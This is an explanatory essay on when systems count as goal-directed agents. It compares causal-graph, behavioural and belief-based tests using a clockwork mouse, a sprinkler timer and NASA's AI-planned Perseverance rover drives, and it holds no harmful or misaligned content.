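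The other, more serious objection is that a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake luck for agency, as with the rock that happens to fit a pipe. It can make the same mistake with fixed plans. On the icy floor where the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, going right is the only best plan if neither the planner nor the mouse can see the cheese. A clockwork mouse that always goes right therefore gets the full 0.69, but so does a toy that can only go right because its wheels have jammed.

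Moving the cheese to the left, and telling the planner, would distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure may not be reliable when circumstances change, and suggest that applying it to behaviour under interventions might fix this. Until someone does so, the score is best understood as evidence about whether behaviour fits a goal, not about whether anything chose the behaviour because it serves that goal.

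They also see advantages in their own approach, which gives a degree rather than a yes or no and doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which variables are mechanisms. But it requires running different policies in the system's surroundings, so a log of the sprinklers would not be enough unless we could also simulate the garden.

They also warn that any deterministic policy can get a perfect score if we take its own actions as the goal. The timer, for example, is maximally goal-directed towards opening the valve at exactly the times it does. So they measure goal-directedness towards something other than the actions themselves, such as where the mouse ends up or how green the grass is.

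### The beliefs of a step counter

If behaviour can't distinguish a planner from its script, the machine's internal states might. Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a test based on these states in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent earns rewards in a world it can't fully see. The test is whether we can treat each of the machine's internal states as a belief about such a world. After every input, the new state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one, and the output must be the best action given that belief. If we can find a world, a set of beliefs and a reward that meet these conditions, Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with that interpretation an agent.

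The sprinkler timer passes easily. It can be modelled as a counter with seven states, one for each day, that advances one state every morning and waters on Mondays and Thursdays. Suppose the lawn needs water on exactly those two days, and the reward is 1 for watering it when it needs water or leaving it alone when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The counter's fourth state can be interpreted as certainty that it is Thursday and that the lawn needs water. The next morning, the counter moves to the Friday state, which is how that belief should change. Every output is the best one for the current belief.

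Although it is raining heavily on the real Thursday, the timer still passes the test as an agent that is certain of Sunday's forecast. Biehl and Virgo require an agent's beliefs to be consistent, not correct, so the test depends only on the machine and not on its actual surroundings. Connecting a rain sensor that the counter ignores would not change the result. If it never rains on Thursdays in the imagined garden, a rain signal on that day is impossible under the interpretation, and the test places no conditions on how a machine responds to an impossible input.

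Simple machines can often be interpreted as having beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) develops the part of the test that deals with beliefs, without the actions or rewards. It shows that every machine has at least a trivial interpretation and that many have several, and that the machine's own workings don't determine which is correct. A machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. A step counter meets that condition more fully than most machines because each state, such as Thursday, can be followed by only one other, in this case Friday.

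Another of their examples is a machine that counts two kinds of signal, which we can interpret as estimating how biased a coin is. Its inputs change what it "believes" about the coin, whereas the sprinkler timer's "beliefs" about the lawn change only with the passing of time. We could exclude the timer by requiring that some inputs change a machine's beliefs, and the timer with the soil probe might still qualify. But that would be close to requiring closed-loop execution, so the idea of belief would add little.

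The timer's supposed beliefs are roughly the predictions the program used on Sunday to write the timetable. Biehl and Virgo point out that their test, unlike that of Kenton and colleagues, doesn't depend on how a machine came to exist. The test can therefore reveal a planner's assumptions in an executor's memory without showing that they came from the planner.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and does not measure any underlying property of the system.

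Some of their examples concern goals that make no difference to behaviour. If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and every route leads into it, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole also looks the same as one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 when the mouse can't affect the outcome, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour then gets the same score, and that whether the mouse affects the outcome can depend on how one models the situation.

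Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Fixed plans make the problem worse, because the same plan can serve many goals. The sprinkler timetable would be much the same whether the program had been trying to keep the grass green, impress the neighbours or use up a tank of stored rainwater. Carrying out the timetable again doesn't help us choose among these goals. If the program still exists, we can ask it to plan for a week when the neighbours are away and see whether it changes the timetable.

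Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that most real settings contain more than one agent. In their example, two mice can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's choice, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

They doubt that looking inside a system will show what its goals are. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They concluded that networks can achieve the same goal in so many different ways that goals leave no consistent pattern in the weights. But these were very small networks that sorted data points, so the result is weak evidence about systems that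 make plans.

They propose watching how systems behave over time in realistic simulations, under varying constraints, rather than trying to detect goals. This would help with scripts even for someone who rejects their wider argument, because an observer can move the balloon in a simulation while the triangle is on its way, which is impossible with a log of past behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* makes a more hopeful case for looking inside the model, though it also argues that behaviour alone is not enough. The researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, cross a grid to a goal one move at a time, and trained a small program to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the reconstructed map. In those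 cases, the model may have been pursuing the right goal with a faulty picture of where things were.

The researchers also tried to predict the model's moves before it made any. Guessing *N* moves at random succeeds with probability 0.25^*N*, which is also the probability of any one script of that length. Using activity recorded between the model's reasoning about the grid and its first move, their program predicted that move correctly 66.5% of the time. Using activity recorded before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model had something like a partial plan in advance, even though it was free to choose each move as it went.

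But a readable plan is not enough to identify an agent, because the same technique would also work on the sprinkler timer, whose memory contains every watering for the week.

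## A thermometer and its blueprint: how the choice of variables moves the agent

A causal graph of the garden can include the timetable in the timer's memory as its own variable, or leave it out and show only the waterings. That choice affects which variable the causal test identifies as a decision. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. Its blueprint, B, affects the finished thermometer, T, which affects whether the reading is correct, C.

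Suppose a modeller includes all three variables in the causal graph. The designer would produce a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, or if the workshop interpreted blueprints differently. The discovery procedure therefore labels the blueprint a decision, the correct reading a utility, and the thermometer a chance variable.

A modeller might draw only the thermometer and the reading. If people measured temperature on another scale, the workshop would make a different thermometer, so the thermometer is the decision in this model. Another modeller might draw only the blueprint and the thermometer. The designer chooses the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the thermometer is the utility in this model.

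The same thermometer is therefore a chance variable, a decision or a utility, depending on what else is in the graph. Kenton and colleagues say that this is not a contradiction, because removing the blueprint changes what the thermometer's mechanism variable means. It is the rule by which a blueprint becomes a thermometer when the blueprint is in the graph, and otherwise it is how likely the workshop is to produce each kind of thermometer.

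Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the workshop builds what the blueprint specifies 95% of the time, and otherwise uses the wrong scale. While customers want Celsius, the designer specifies Celsius, and 95% of the thermometers are in Celsius. If customers switch to Fahrenheit, the designer does too, and only 5% are in Celsius:

P(T = Celsius) = 0.95 × P(B = Celsius) + 0.05 × P(B = Fahrenheit)

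The 0.95 and 0.05 describe the workshop and stay the same after the switch. The probabilities for B change because the designer responds to customers. A graph without the blueprint has a variable only for the left-hand side of the equation, which combines the workshop's reliability with the designer's choice.

### Leaving out the card

The same thing happens with fixed plans. The full graph of the clockwork mouse runs from the plan on the card, through the mouse's move and position, to finding the cheese. In this graph, the plan is the decision and the move is a chance variable.

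If the plan is left out of the graph, the mechanism variable for the move represents how likely the mouse is to go each way, rather than how the mouse is wired. That likelihood depends on what the planner writes. If the cheese is going to be on the left and the planner knows this in time, the mouse goes left. The procedure therefore finds a terminal arrow from the cheese odds to the rule for the move, and labels the move a decision. The graph is now identical to the one for the live mouse, which made its own choice.

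The wiring has dropped out of sight, because a planner that knows about a reversal compensates for it.

The table shows how the labels change with the variables in the graph, assuming that the planner learns of every change before writing the card.

| Variables in the graph | Plan | Move | Position | Finding the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Decision | Chance | Chance | Utility |
| All but the plan | – | Decision | Chance | Utility |
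| Position and cheese only | – | – | Decision | Utility |
| Plan and move only | Decision | Utility | – | – |
| Move only | – | Chance | – | – |

In a graph with at least two variables, the earliest is always the decision and the last is always the utility. Even the mouse's final position, which depends partly on whether the mouse slips, becomes a decision if the graph contains nothing earlier. In the garden example, the graph has one decision if it includes the timetable and seven if it doesn't, one for each morning's watering.

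### A fact about the mouse or about the drawing?

These results seem to undermine the idea that agency exists only at planning time, because anyone who wants the executed steps to count as decisions can leave the plan out of the causal model's variables.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) discuss a similar problem about causes in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. They hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once someone has chosen them, the effects of intervening on them are objective and can in principle be checked. After a car crash, for example, a traffic engineer might blame the road's design, while a sociologist might blame the pub where the driver got drunk. Both answers can be reasonable, and the two experts can still agree about what would have happened if the road had been better or the pub had been shut.

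The same distinction applies to the mouse. Which variable is labelled a "decision" depends on how the graph is drawn, but the graph doesn't affect when it becomes too late for new information to change the mouse's move. If the cheese moves after the planner has finished, the mouse still follows the old plan, whether or not the graph includes the card. An experimenter who made only such late changes would find no decision, even in the graph without the plan.

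Similarly, the speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but observers in both places agree on whether the two trains collide.

Roman Leventov raised a deeper objection in the comments on the online article by Kenton and colleagues. He argued that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can intervene on it except through the variable it governs. Tom Everitt replied that the definition is valuable mainly because someone could in principle run the experiments, which keeps the reasoning tied to something real. Leventov's objection is weaker for a software planner, because people can replace its rule and see what it writes.

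### Four properties and a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that every part of the concept of agency depends on prior choices like these. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Drawing mainly on a 2009 account by Barandiaran and others, they list four properties that a system needs:

- individuality, meaning a boundary between the system and its surroundings
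- being the source of its own actions
- normativity, meaning that it has goals or norms
- adaptivity, meaning that it steers what happens in light of those goals.

To decide whether a system has these properties, an observer needs a *reference frame*. It consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables or something similar, a principle for recognising meaningful goals, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

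Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may count it as part of themselves or part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. The same choice applies to the sprinkler timer. If we draw the boundary around the program alone, the timer is a tool the program uses. If we draw it around both, the timer is part of the possible agent. If we draw it around the timer alone, the timetable is an outside input.

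To illustrate the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird flapping its wings. The timer falls somewhere between the two, because its own motor opens the valve but its instructions come from elsewhere. Abel and colleagues, drawing on Kenton and colleagues, say that whether a system is the source of its action depends entirely on the choice of causal variables.

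Attributing goals requires a choice because we can describe even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees, and we need a reason to exclude such goals. An observer also has to decide whether responding to inputs under a fixed rule, as the timer with the soil probe does, counts as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof to later work. They claim that some systems contain an agent under one plausible choice of variables and no agent under another. The thermometer example doesn't establish this, because all three of its graphs contain an agent. Replying to a comment on his and his colleagues' article, Zachary Kenton said he expected a system with some agency to still have some after a switch to coarser variables. He did not expect the number of agents or the choice of decision variables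 to stay the same, and he had no results on the question.

MacDermott and colleagues give an example that fits the claim better. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a graph that contains only the sprinkler and the grass. He can still walk around his garden, so he may be an agent in a graph that includes his walks.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is stronger than their argument supports. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the choice of variables is subjective, but they still expect people to defend it. A lawyer who blames a crash on faulty brakes has to justify the model behind that claim, and the opposing lawyer can attack it. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they help predict or explain what a system does. By that standard, there is a good case for including the plan.

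### Why draw the plan?

One reason is that the card fits the advice Kenton and colleagues give modellers, which is to choose variables that people know how to measure and change, and to avoid pairs where a value of one logically rules out a value of the other. Anyone can read the card or swap it before the mouse sets off. The mouse can also go left when the card is marked "right", since the wiring might be reversed.

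Halpern (2014) gives a second reason in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*. He examined five cases in which a standard definition of causation seemed to give the wrong answer. In each, he found that the original model fitted two different stories, about which people would have different intuitions. He distinguished the stories by using a more careful model, which in four of the cases added variables describing how the cause produced its effect.

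In a familiar puzzle, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If a causal diagram includes only the two throws and the bottle, the rule is that the bottle breaks if either of them throws. The same rule would hold if both rocks hit the bottle together, but then we would want to say both throws caused it to break. Adding variables for which rocks hit the bottle distinguishes the two cases.

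The graph without the card also fits both a live mouse that chooses for itself and a clockwork mouse with a planner. If news of the cheese arrives before the planner writes the card, the two mice behave the same way. If it arrives later, but before the mice set off, the live mouse can still change direction, while the clockwork mouse follows its outdated card. The graph with the card shows why they differ and suggests replacing the card as a remedy.

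But adding detail does not always make agency easier to find. Suppose we also add to the graph the planner's code and the file that describes the ice, the wiring and the cheese. The computer produces a plan from the code and the file by a rule that stays the same wherever the cheese is, so the plan is no longer a decision. The file changes when the cheese moves, but it would do so even if no planner used it, so it isn't a decision either. If the programmer wrote code that could handle any arrangement, the code doesn't change when the cheese moves, and the graph contains no agent.

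This is the sceptic's argument about language models with fixed weights, applied to a planner. It is also a problem for Kenton's expectation, because a graph with no agent gains one when the code and the file are left out. Adding the plan to the graph shows that the mouse merely follows the card, but a similar addition can show that the planner merely follows its code.

The label can also change back. Halpern proved that adding variables to a model, while preserving the relations among the existing ones, can switch the answer to "did this cause that?" between yes and no indefinitely. He also showed that, under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, extra variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse.

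No such rule holds for the label "decision", which can change each time we add a variable. Suppose a person follows the instructions on a planner's card to earn a bonus. If the graph includes neither the card nor the bonus, the person's move is a decision. Adding the card makes the move a chance variable, because the person does what the card says. Adding the bonus as well makes it a decision again, because the person obeys the card for the sake of the bonus.

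The case for including the plan in the graph is therefore strongest when someone could read or change the plan before the executor finishes, or when important news could arrive in the meantime. A timetable that runs for a week easily qualifies. If a planner sends each instruction a millisecond before the executor carries it out, leaving the instructions out of the graph loses very little.

### Can a planner and its executor form one agent?

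Leaving out the card means treating the planner and the mouse as a single decision-maker. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group can legitimately be treated this way. They worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has individually. They count a group as an agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does.

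They use *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller first matches each variable in the simple model to one or more variables in the detailed model, then specifies how to translate values and interventions from the detailed model to the simple one. Some variables in the detailed model may have no match.

There are now two ways to predict the effect of an intervention. One is to make it in the detailed model and translate the outcome. The other is to translate the intervention and make it in the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction if both give the same probabilities for every intervention that the modeller can translate:

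P(translated outcome, after the detailed intervention) = P(simple outcome, after the translated intervention)

The abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, some intervention on the detailed model can produce every possible setting of the simple model's rules.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the actor-critic system, in which a critic scores actions and an actor picks the one with the highest score. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could treat the whole system as a single agent seeking reward, but gave no argument for it. Leventov, working from a textbook version of the algorithm, also thought a single agent was the best model.

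In Jørgensen and colleagues' version, there are two actions and two possible states of the world. Let *s* be the probability that an action leads to state 1, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic tries to predict the reward accurately, so it gives the action a score of

(1 − *s*)*r*₀ + *s* *r*₁

Suppose the reward probabilities are 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. An action that leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 scores 0.38, and one that leads there with probability 0.6 scores 0.56, so the actor picks the second. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the scores to 0.62 and 0.44, so the actor picks the first.

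A single agent that cared only about the reward would always make the same choice as the actor, because the critic's score equals the reward that agent would expect. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the actor and the critic, which together pursue the reward even though neither is trying to maximise it.

The same check works for the clockwork mouse. In the simple model, one agent chooses the move to maximise the chance of finding the cheese. In the detailed model, the planner writes whichever word will produce that move. The two models agree however we set the ice and the cheese odds. They also agree if someone rewires the mouse so that it always goes right, which translates to forcing the single agent to go right. The graph without the card therefore faithfully summarises the planner and the mouse together, for changes that the planner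 knows about in time.

### When the parts don't fit together

A planner and its executor can be harder to treat as one agent if the executor is also trying to achieve the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that share a utility and each choose 0 or 1. The utility is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if their choices differ.

Suppose a planner and a human executor have these payoffs, where 0 is an old notation for plans and 1 is a better new one. If both use the old notation, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep using it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would merge them into one agent because they share a utility. But a single agent choosing for both would always pick the new notation, so the single-agent model fails to describe them. If each assumed that the other would adapt, both would pick the new notation and the single-agent model would fit.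 The problem doesn't arise with the clockwork mouse, because it makes no choices that the planner would have to coordinate with.

The match is also inexact if the executor is unreliable. If the mouse misreads one card in ten, it goes right only 90% of the time when right is the better move, whereas a single agent in full control of the move would go right every time. The simple model may still be a good approximation.

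Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate approximate abstraction with a simulation of five countries, whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the result by treating each country as an agent. Compared with a prediction that ignored the changes, this reduced the error by 88.6% when each country adopted its median vote, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The citizens were the same in both cases, so how well a group can be modelled as a single agent depends heavily on how its members' choices are combined. Similarly, an executor that took each day's instructions from a different planner, chosen at random, might fit the single-agent model poorly even if every planner were excellent.

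### Parts that respond to nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result about *non-trivial* agents (Proposition 16) that can rule out a collective agent. By their basic definition, anything can be an agent, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent with no preference among outcomes. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently, given the same inputs, under at least two settings of the rules that govern other variables.

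Suppose a simple model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and one variable in the simple model stands for a group of parts in the detailed one. By Proposition 16, this variable is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. First, every part in the group has an *independent mechanism*, meaning its rule stays the same whatever happens to the other rules. Second, the translation never turns two different inputs to the group into the same input in the simple model.

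The proof compares any two settings of the other rules in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some intervention on the detailed model. The rules of the parts are the same under both interventions, so the group responds to any given input in the same way under both. The translation keeps different inputs distinct, so the variable in the simple model must also respond in the same way in both settings. It therefore never meets the requirement for a non-trivial agent.

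The result applies to the executed steps of a fixed plan. One variable, "the week's watering", can stand for all seven mornings, with the full timetable as its input. Each morning, the timer delivers the amount of water the timetable specifies, regardless of how the grass responds to water. The week's watering is therefore not a non-trivial agent, however long the timetable is.

The condition on inputs matters because a careless summary can make the timer appear to adapt. Suppose the simple model records only that the timetable contains 55 minutes of watering. The program schedules 20 minutes on Monday and 35 on Thursday for one kind of grass, and the reverse for another. In the simple model, the input is 55 minutes in both cases, but the watering changes with the grass. The timer seems to choose how to divide the watering because the summary left out the division that the program had already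 chosen.

If we add the planner to the group, the condition on independent mechanisms fails because the planner's rule responds to the grass. Proposition 16 then no longer applies, so it can't rule out that the planner and the executor form an agent, but this doesn't show that they do. The comparison with a single agent provides the missing evidence for the clockwork mouse, but it fails for a planner and a person who are stuck with an old notation.

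Whether the planner's mechanism counts as independent also depends on which changes the model allows. If the only changes allowed are to the ice and the cheese after the planner has written the card, none of them can alter what the planner wrote. The planner's rule is then as unresponsive as the mouse's wiring, and Proposition 16 rules out a non-trivial agent even when the group includes both.

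## A Mars rover driven by a plan written on Earth

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes an AI model had planned on Earth. This case resembles that of the clockwork mouse, with a list of waypoints instead of a word on a card. But people checked and changed the plan before sending it, and the rover could do some of its own steering.

### What the model planned

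NASA defines a waypoint as a fixed location where the rover starts following a new set of instructions. Human drivers usually choose the waypoints and place them no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

Claude planned the route using pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars satellite, and data on the ground's slope. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers also gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from an earlier Mars mission.

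Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover's pictures from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than the pictures from orbit, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

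Human drivers set the first short stretch of the 10 December drive, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, according to *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, NASA's caption to an image of that drive. Anthropic mentions that Claude hadn't seen the ground-level pictures. These details don't quite match NASA's description of the route as planned "without the input of human route planners", from the same imagery and data that those planners use.

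The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. Neither organisation names the version of Claude or lists all the changes the drivers made.

### What could still change the route

While Claude was planning, different terrain in the orbital pictures could have led to a different route. The causal test also requires the route to depend on the effects of driving. To pass, Claude would have to choose different waypoints if it knew that the wheels gripped sand well and slipped on bedrock. Neither NASA nor Anthropic reports testing this. Claude's revisions of its own route suggest that it was choosing waypoints for where they would take the rover, but a model could also avoid sand just because the human routes it had learned from avoid sand. Someone could easily check by giving the model the same map with a description of a different rover.

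During the checks, the simulation could show that a command would take the rover somewhere unexpected, and the drivers could respond to things Claude had no information about, such as the exact position of the ripples. The plan that went to Mars therefore had at least two planners with different information. Leaving the drivers out of the causal graph would attribute their adjustments to Claude.

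Sending the plan to Mars ruled out most other influences on the drive. Anthropic puts the distance at 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal covers in about twenty minutes, so a report of trouble and the reply to it would take about forty. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), an account of the rover's recent driving by its JPL team, gives its average speed when steering itself as about 93 metres an hour, so it could travel about 62 metres before the reply arrived. In practice, the operators send a route and see the results later, so nobody on Earth can supervise a drive the way the owner standing by the garden tap supervised the sprinklers.

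The rover still had choices to make on the way. Its AutoNav software steers around obstacles between waypoints, but it has only the rover's own view and can't plan far ahead. According to NASA's caption, on 10 December the software could pick routes only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. NASA doesn't say who drew them. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, which accompanies an animation of the drive, describes the rover considering different paths from moment to moment.

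It is unclear how much of the two December drives the rover steered itself, because neither Maimone and colleagues nor the accounts from NASA and Anthropic give the drive mode. Maimone and colleagues list several modes. In the standard self-driving mode, the rover avoids obstacles it detects. In another, it stops at obstacles but does not steer around them. In a third, it follows the path from Earth and ignores its own analysis of the terrain. Their table attributes about 75% of the distance covered since landing to the self-driving mode and 23% to the third mode, though their text puts autonomous driving at over 90%. The animation rules out blind driving for the whole of 10 December, but no similar evidence exists for 8 December.

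On NASA's map, the actual route on the second day lies very close to the planned one. That doesn't show whether the rover could depart from the plan either, because a rover that was free to avoid rocks would also follow the plan if it met none.

The table assumes that the rover was in its self-driving mode.

| Change | Claude | Drivers checking the plan | Rover on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boulder field visible from orbit | Could plan around it | Could correct a mistake | Could avoid single rocks |
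| Ripples clear only from the ground | Could not respond | Changed the route | Could respond only within its zones |
| A rock rolls onto the path during the drive | Could not respond | Could not respond | Could steer around it |
| The wheels slip far more than expected | Could not respond | Could not respond | Could stop |
| Scientists prefer another destination after the drive begins | Could not respond | Could not respond | Could not respond |

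The waypoints were a fixed plan, but the movements of the wheels were not. AutoNav compares possible paths before taking one and replans every few moments within limits set on Earth, so it is itself a small planner. If "the plan" means the waypoints, planning ended before transmission, but if it means the path of the wheels, planning continued until the rover stopped.

### The next drive

Perseverance usually gets a series of plans, and its operators write each one in light of how the previous drive went. The 10 December drive had to start where the 8 December drive stopped, but neither NASA nor Anthropic says whether the first drive affected the second's waypoints in any other way. Earlier in the mission, when people chose the routes, there were clearer cases of one drive affecting the next plan, which Maimone and colleagues describe.

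In autumn 2024, the rover began climbing out of Jezero Crater up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The team expected an easy climb because the ground looked like terrain that rovers had crossed before. But it was much looser, and many drives stopped early because the wheels slipped too much. The planners noticed rocks poking out on the northern side of the hill and guessed that it would be less slippery there. They had the rover drive there across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once, and it eventually reached the top.

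Wheel slip affects the rover as ice affects the mouse, because the same command now moves the rover a different distance. During a single drive, discovering the slip could do little except end the drive. Over several weeks, it led to changes in the route and in how the rover drove.

The planners can also change the rover's rules between drives. Perseverance measures its movement by tracking features in its pictures, and normally stops if this fails too often. Later that year it reached a 75-metre stretch so featureless that two drives ended in faults. For a third drive, five Martian days later, the planners switched off the usual response to failed measurements and required only one success every 20 metres. They judged this safe because the rover can free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres,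 but the rover carried on until it reached ground its cameras could track.

Changes to the software take much longer. For two months in the spring of 2024, the rover couldn't use AutoNav because the ground was too rocky or steeper than the software's limit of 16 degrees. A team started revising AutoNav that April, and the rover began using the new version in August 2025. Anyone planning a drive in May 2024 had to treat the slope limit as fixed, but within two years it had also changed in response to how driving had gone.

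### A series of fixed choices that adapts

A system can adapt even if each of its choices is fixed. The algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to illustrate repeated choices adapts because its rule in each round depends on the results of earlier rounds. Computer scientists call its task a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

Kenton and colleagues merge two rounds into one graph. Observing the algorithm's rule in this graph means observing it in the second round, but intervening on a mechanism means setting it in both rounds. A change to the rewards must be in place from the first round so that the algorithm can learn from it. The arrow from the reward mechanism to the algorithm's rule is terminal, so the algorithm's choice is a decision variable.

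Some invented numbers for the slippery hill show what this amounts to. Suppose a drive up the middle succeeds 20% of the time and a drive up the northern side succeeds 90% of the time. A simple planner repeats yesterday's route if it worked and switches if it didn't. Let *n* be the share of days on which it chooses north. In the long run, switches to the north must be as common as switches away from it:

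0.8 × (1 − *n*) = 0.1 × *n*

This gives *n* = 8/9, so the planner goes north on about 89% of days, and about 82% of its drives succeed.

If the two sides of the hill are swapped after the planner has sent one day's plan, so that the middle becomes the better route, that plan stays the same and its chance of success falls to about 28%. If the swap is permanent, the series of plans adapts even though each plan is fixed. The planner ends up choosing north on only 11% of days, and its success rate returns to 82%.

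The planner also passes the check for whether it changes its choices because of their effects. Suppose every drive has the same chance of success whichever way it goes. The planner then chooses north half the time in the long run, whether that chance is 30% or 70%. A thermostat fails this check because, with its heater disconnected, it still calls for heat more often in a cold room than in a warm one. Repetition alone therefore doesn't turn every frozen policy into an agent, because the results of earlier choices also have to shape later ones.

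But we can also describe the simple planner as a frozen policy, because its rule of repeating successes and switching after failures never changes. If we treat the whole campaign as a single round, yesterday's result is just an observation, and the planner can no more revise its rule than a timer with a soil probe can. If we treat each day as a round, the planner's daily choice of route adapts. Our description of the human drivers depends less on the time scale, since they came up with driving backwards across the slope after simpler methods had failed.

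### How often to replan

If each plan is fixed only until the next one, the time between plans matters. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that changes while an agent moves around it. The agents scored points by reaching holes before the holes disappeared. "Bold" agents finished their plans before reconsidering them, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time thinking. Cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

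A small calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how both results can arise. Suppose looking at the world and making a new plan takes as long as three steps. At each step there is a probability *h* that something changes and makes the rest of the plan useless until the next look. If the agent takes *k* steps between looks, the number of useful steps it completes per unit of time is

[(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … + (1 − *h*)^*k*] ÷ (*k* + 3)

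The last column of the table leaves out the 3, as if looking and planning took no time.

| Steps between looks | *h* = 5% | *h* = 20% | *h* = 5%, looking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Ten steps is the best interval in the table for the slower world, and five is the best for the faster one. If looking takes no time, it is best to look after every step.

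An agent can also wait until something goes wrong before it reconsiders. Perseverance does this with its daily schedule, which is separate from its choice of path. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that for more than two years after the landing, people on Earth set the times of the rover's activities in advance. Since October 2023, a program on the rover called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule. It runs again when, for example, an activity fails or finishes early or late by more than a set amount, according to slides from JPL (2025). To save computing time, it doesn't go back over activities it has already scheduled.

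On Board Planner, which replaced the old fixed timings, has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days. People still write those plans and choose the activities in them, so a typical plan's content is now fixed for a day or two while the rover changes the timing.

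### Robots that act in blocks

Many recent robots alternate between looking and acting blind on a much shorter time scale. A neural network trained to imitate human demonstrations predicts a block of perhaps fifty movements from an observation of the scene. The robot carries out some or all of them, then looks again. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that local feedback may continue in the meantime, but new observations don't alter the sequence unless something interrupts it. Each block is a fixed plan that typically lasts a second or less.

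Researchers can vary how many movements the robot makes before it looks again without changing its network. Some of the results match the calculation above. In 40 simulated tasks, *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) reports that a standard robot succeeded 75.9% of the time when it looked again after every movement, 71.0% when it looked after every 25 movements and 53.9% when it looked after every 50. A robot with a redesigned network did about as well when it looked after every movement, but its success rate fell less when it looked less often, from 76.2% to 61.8%.

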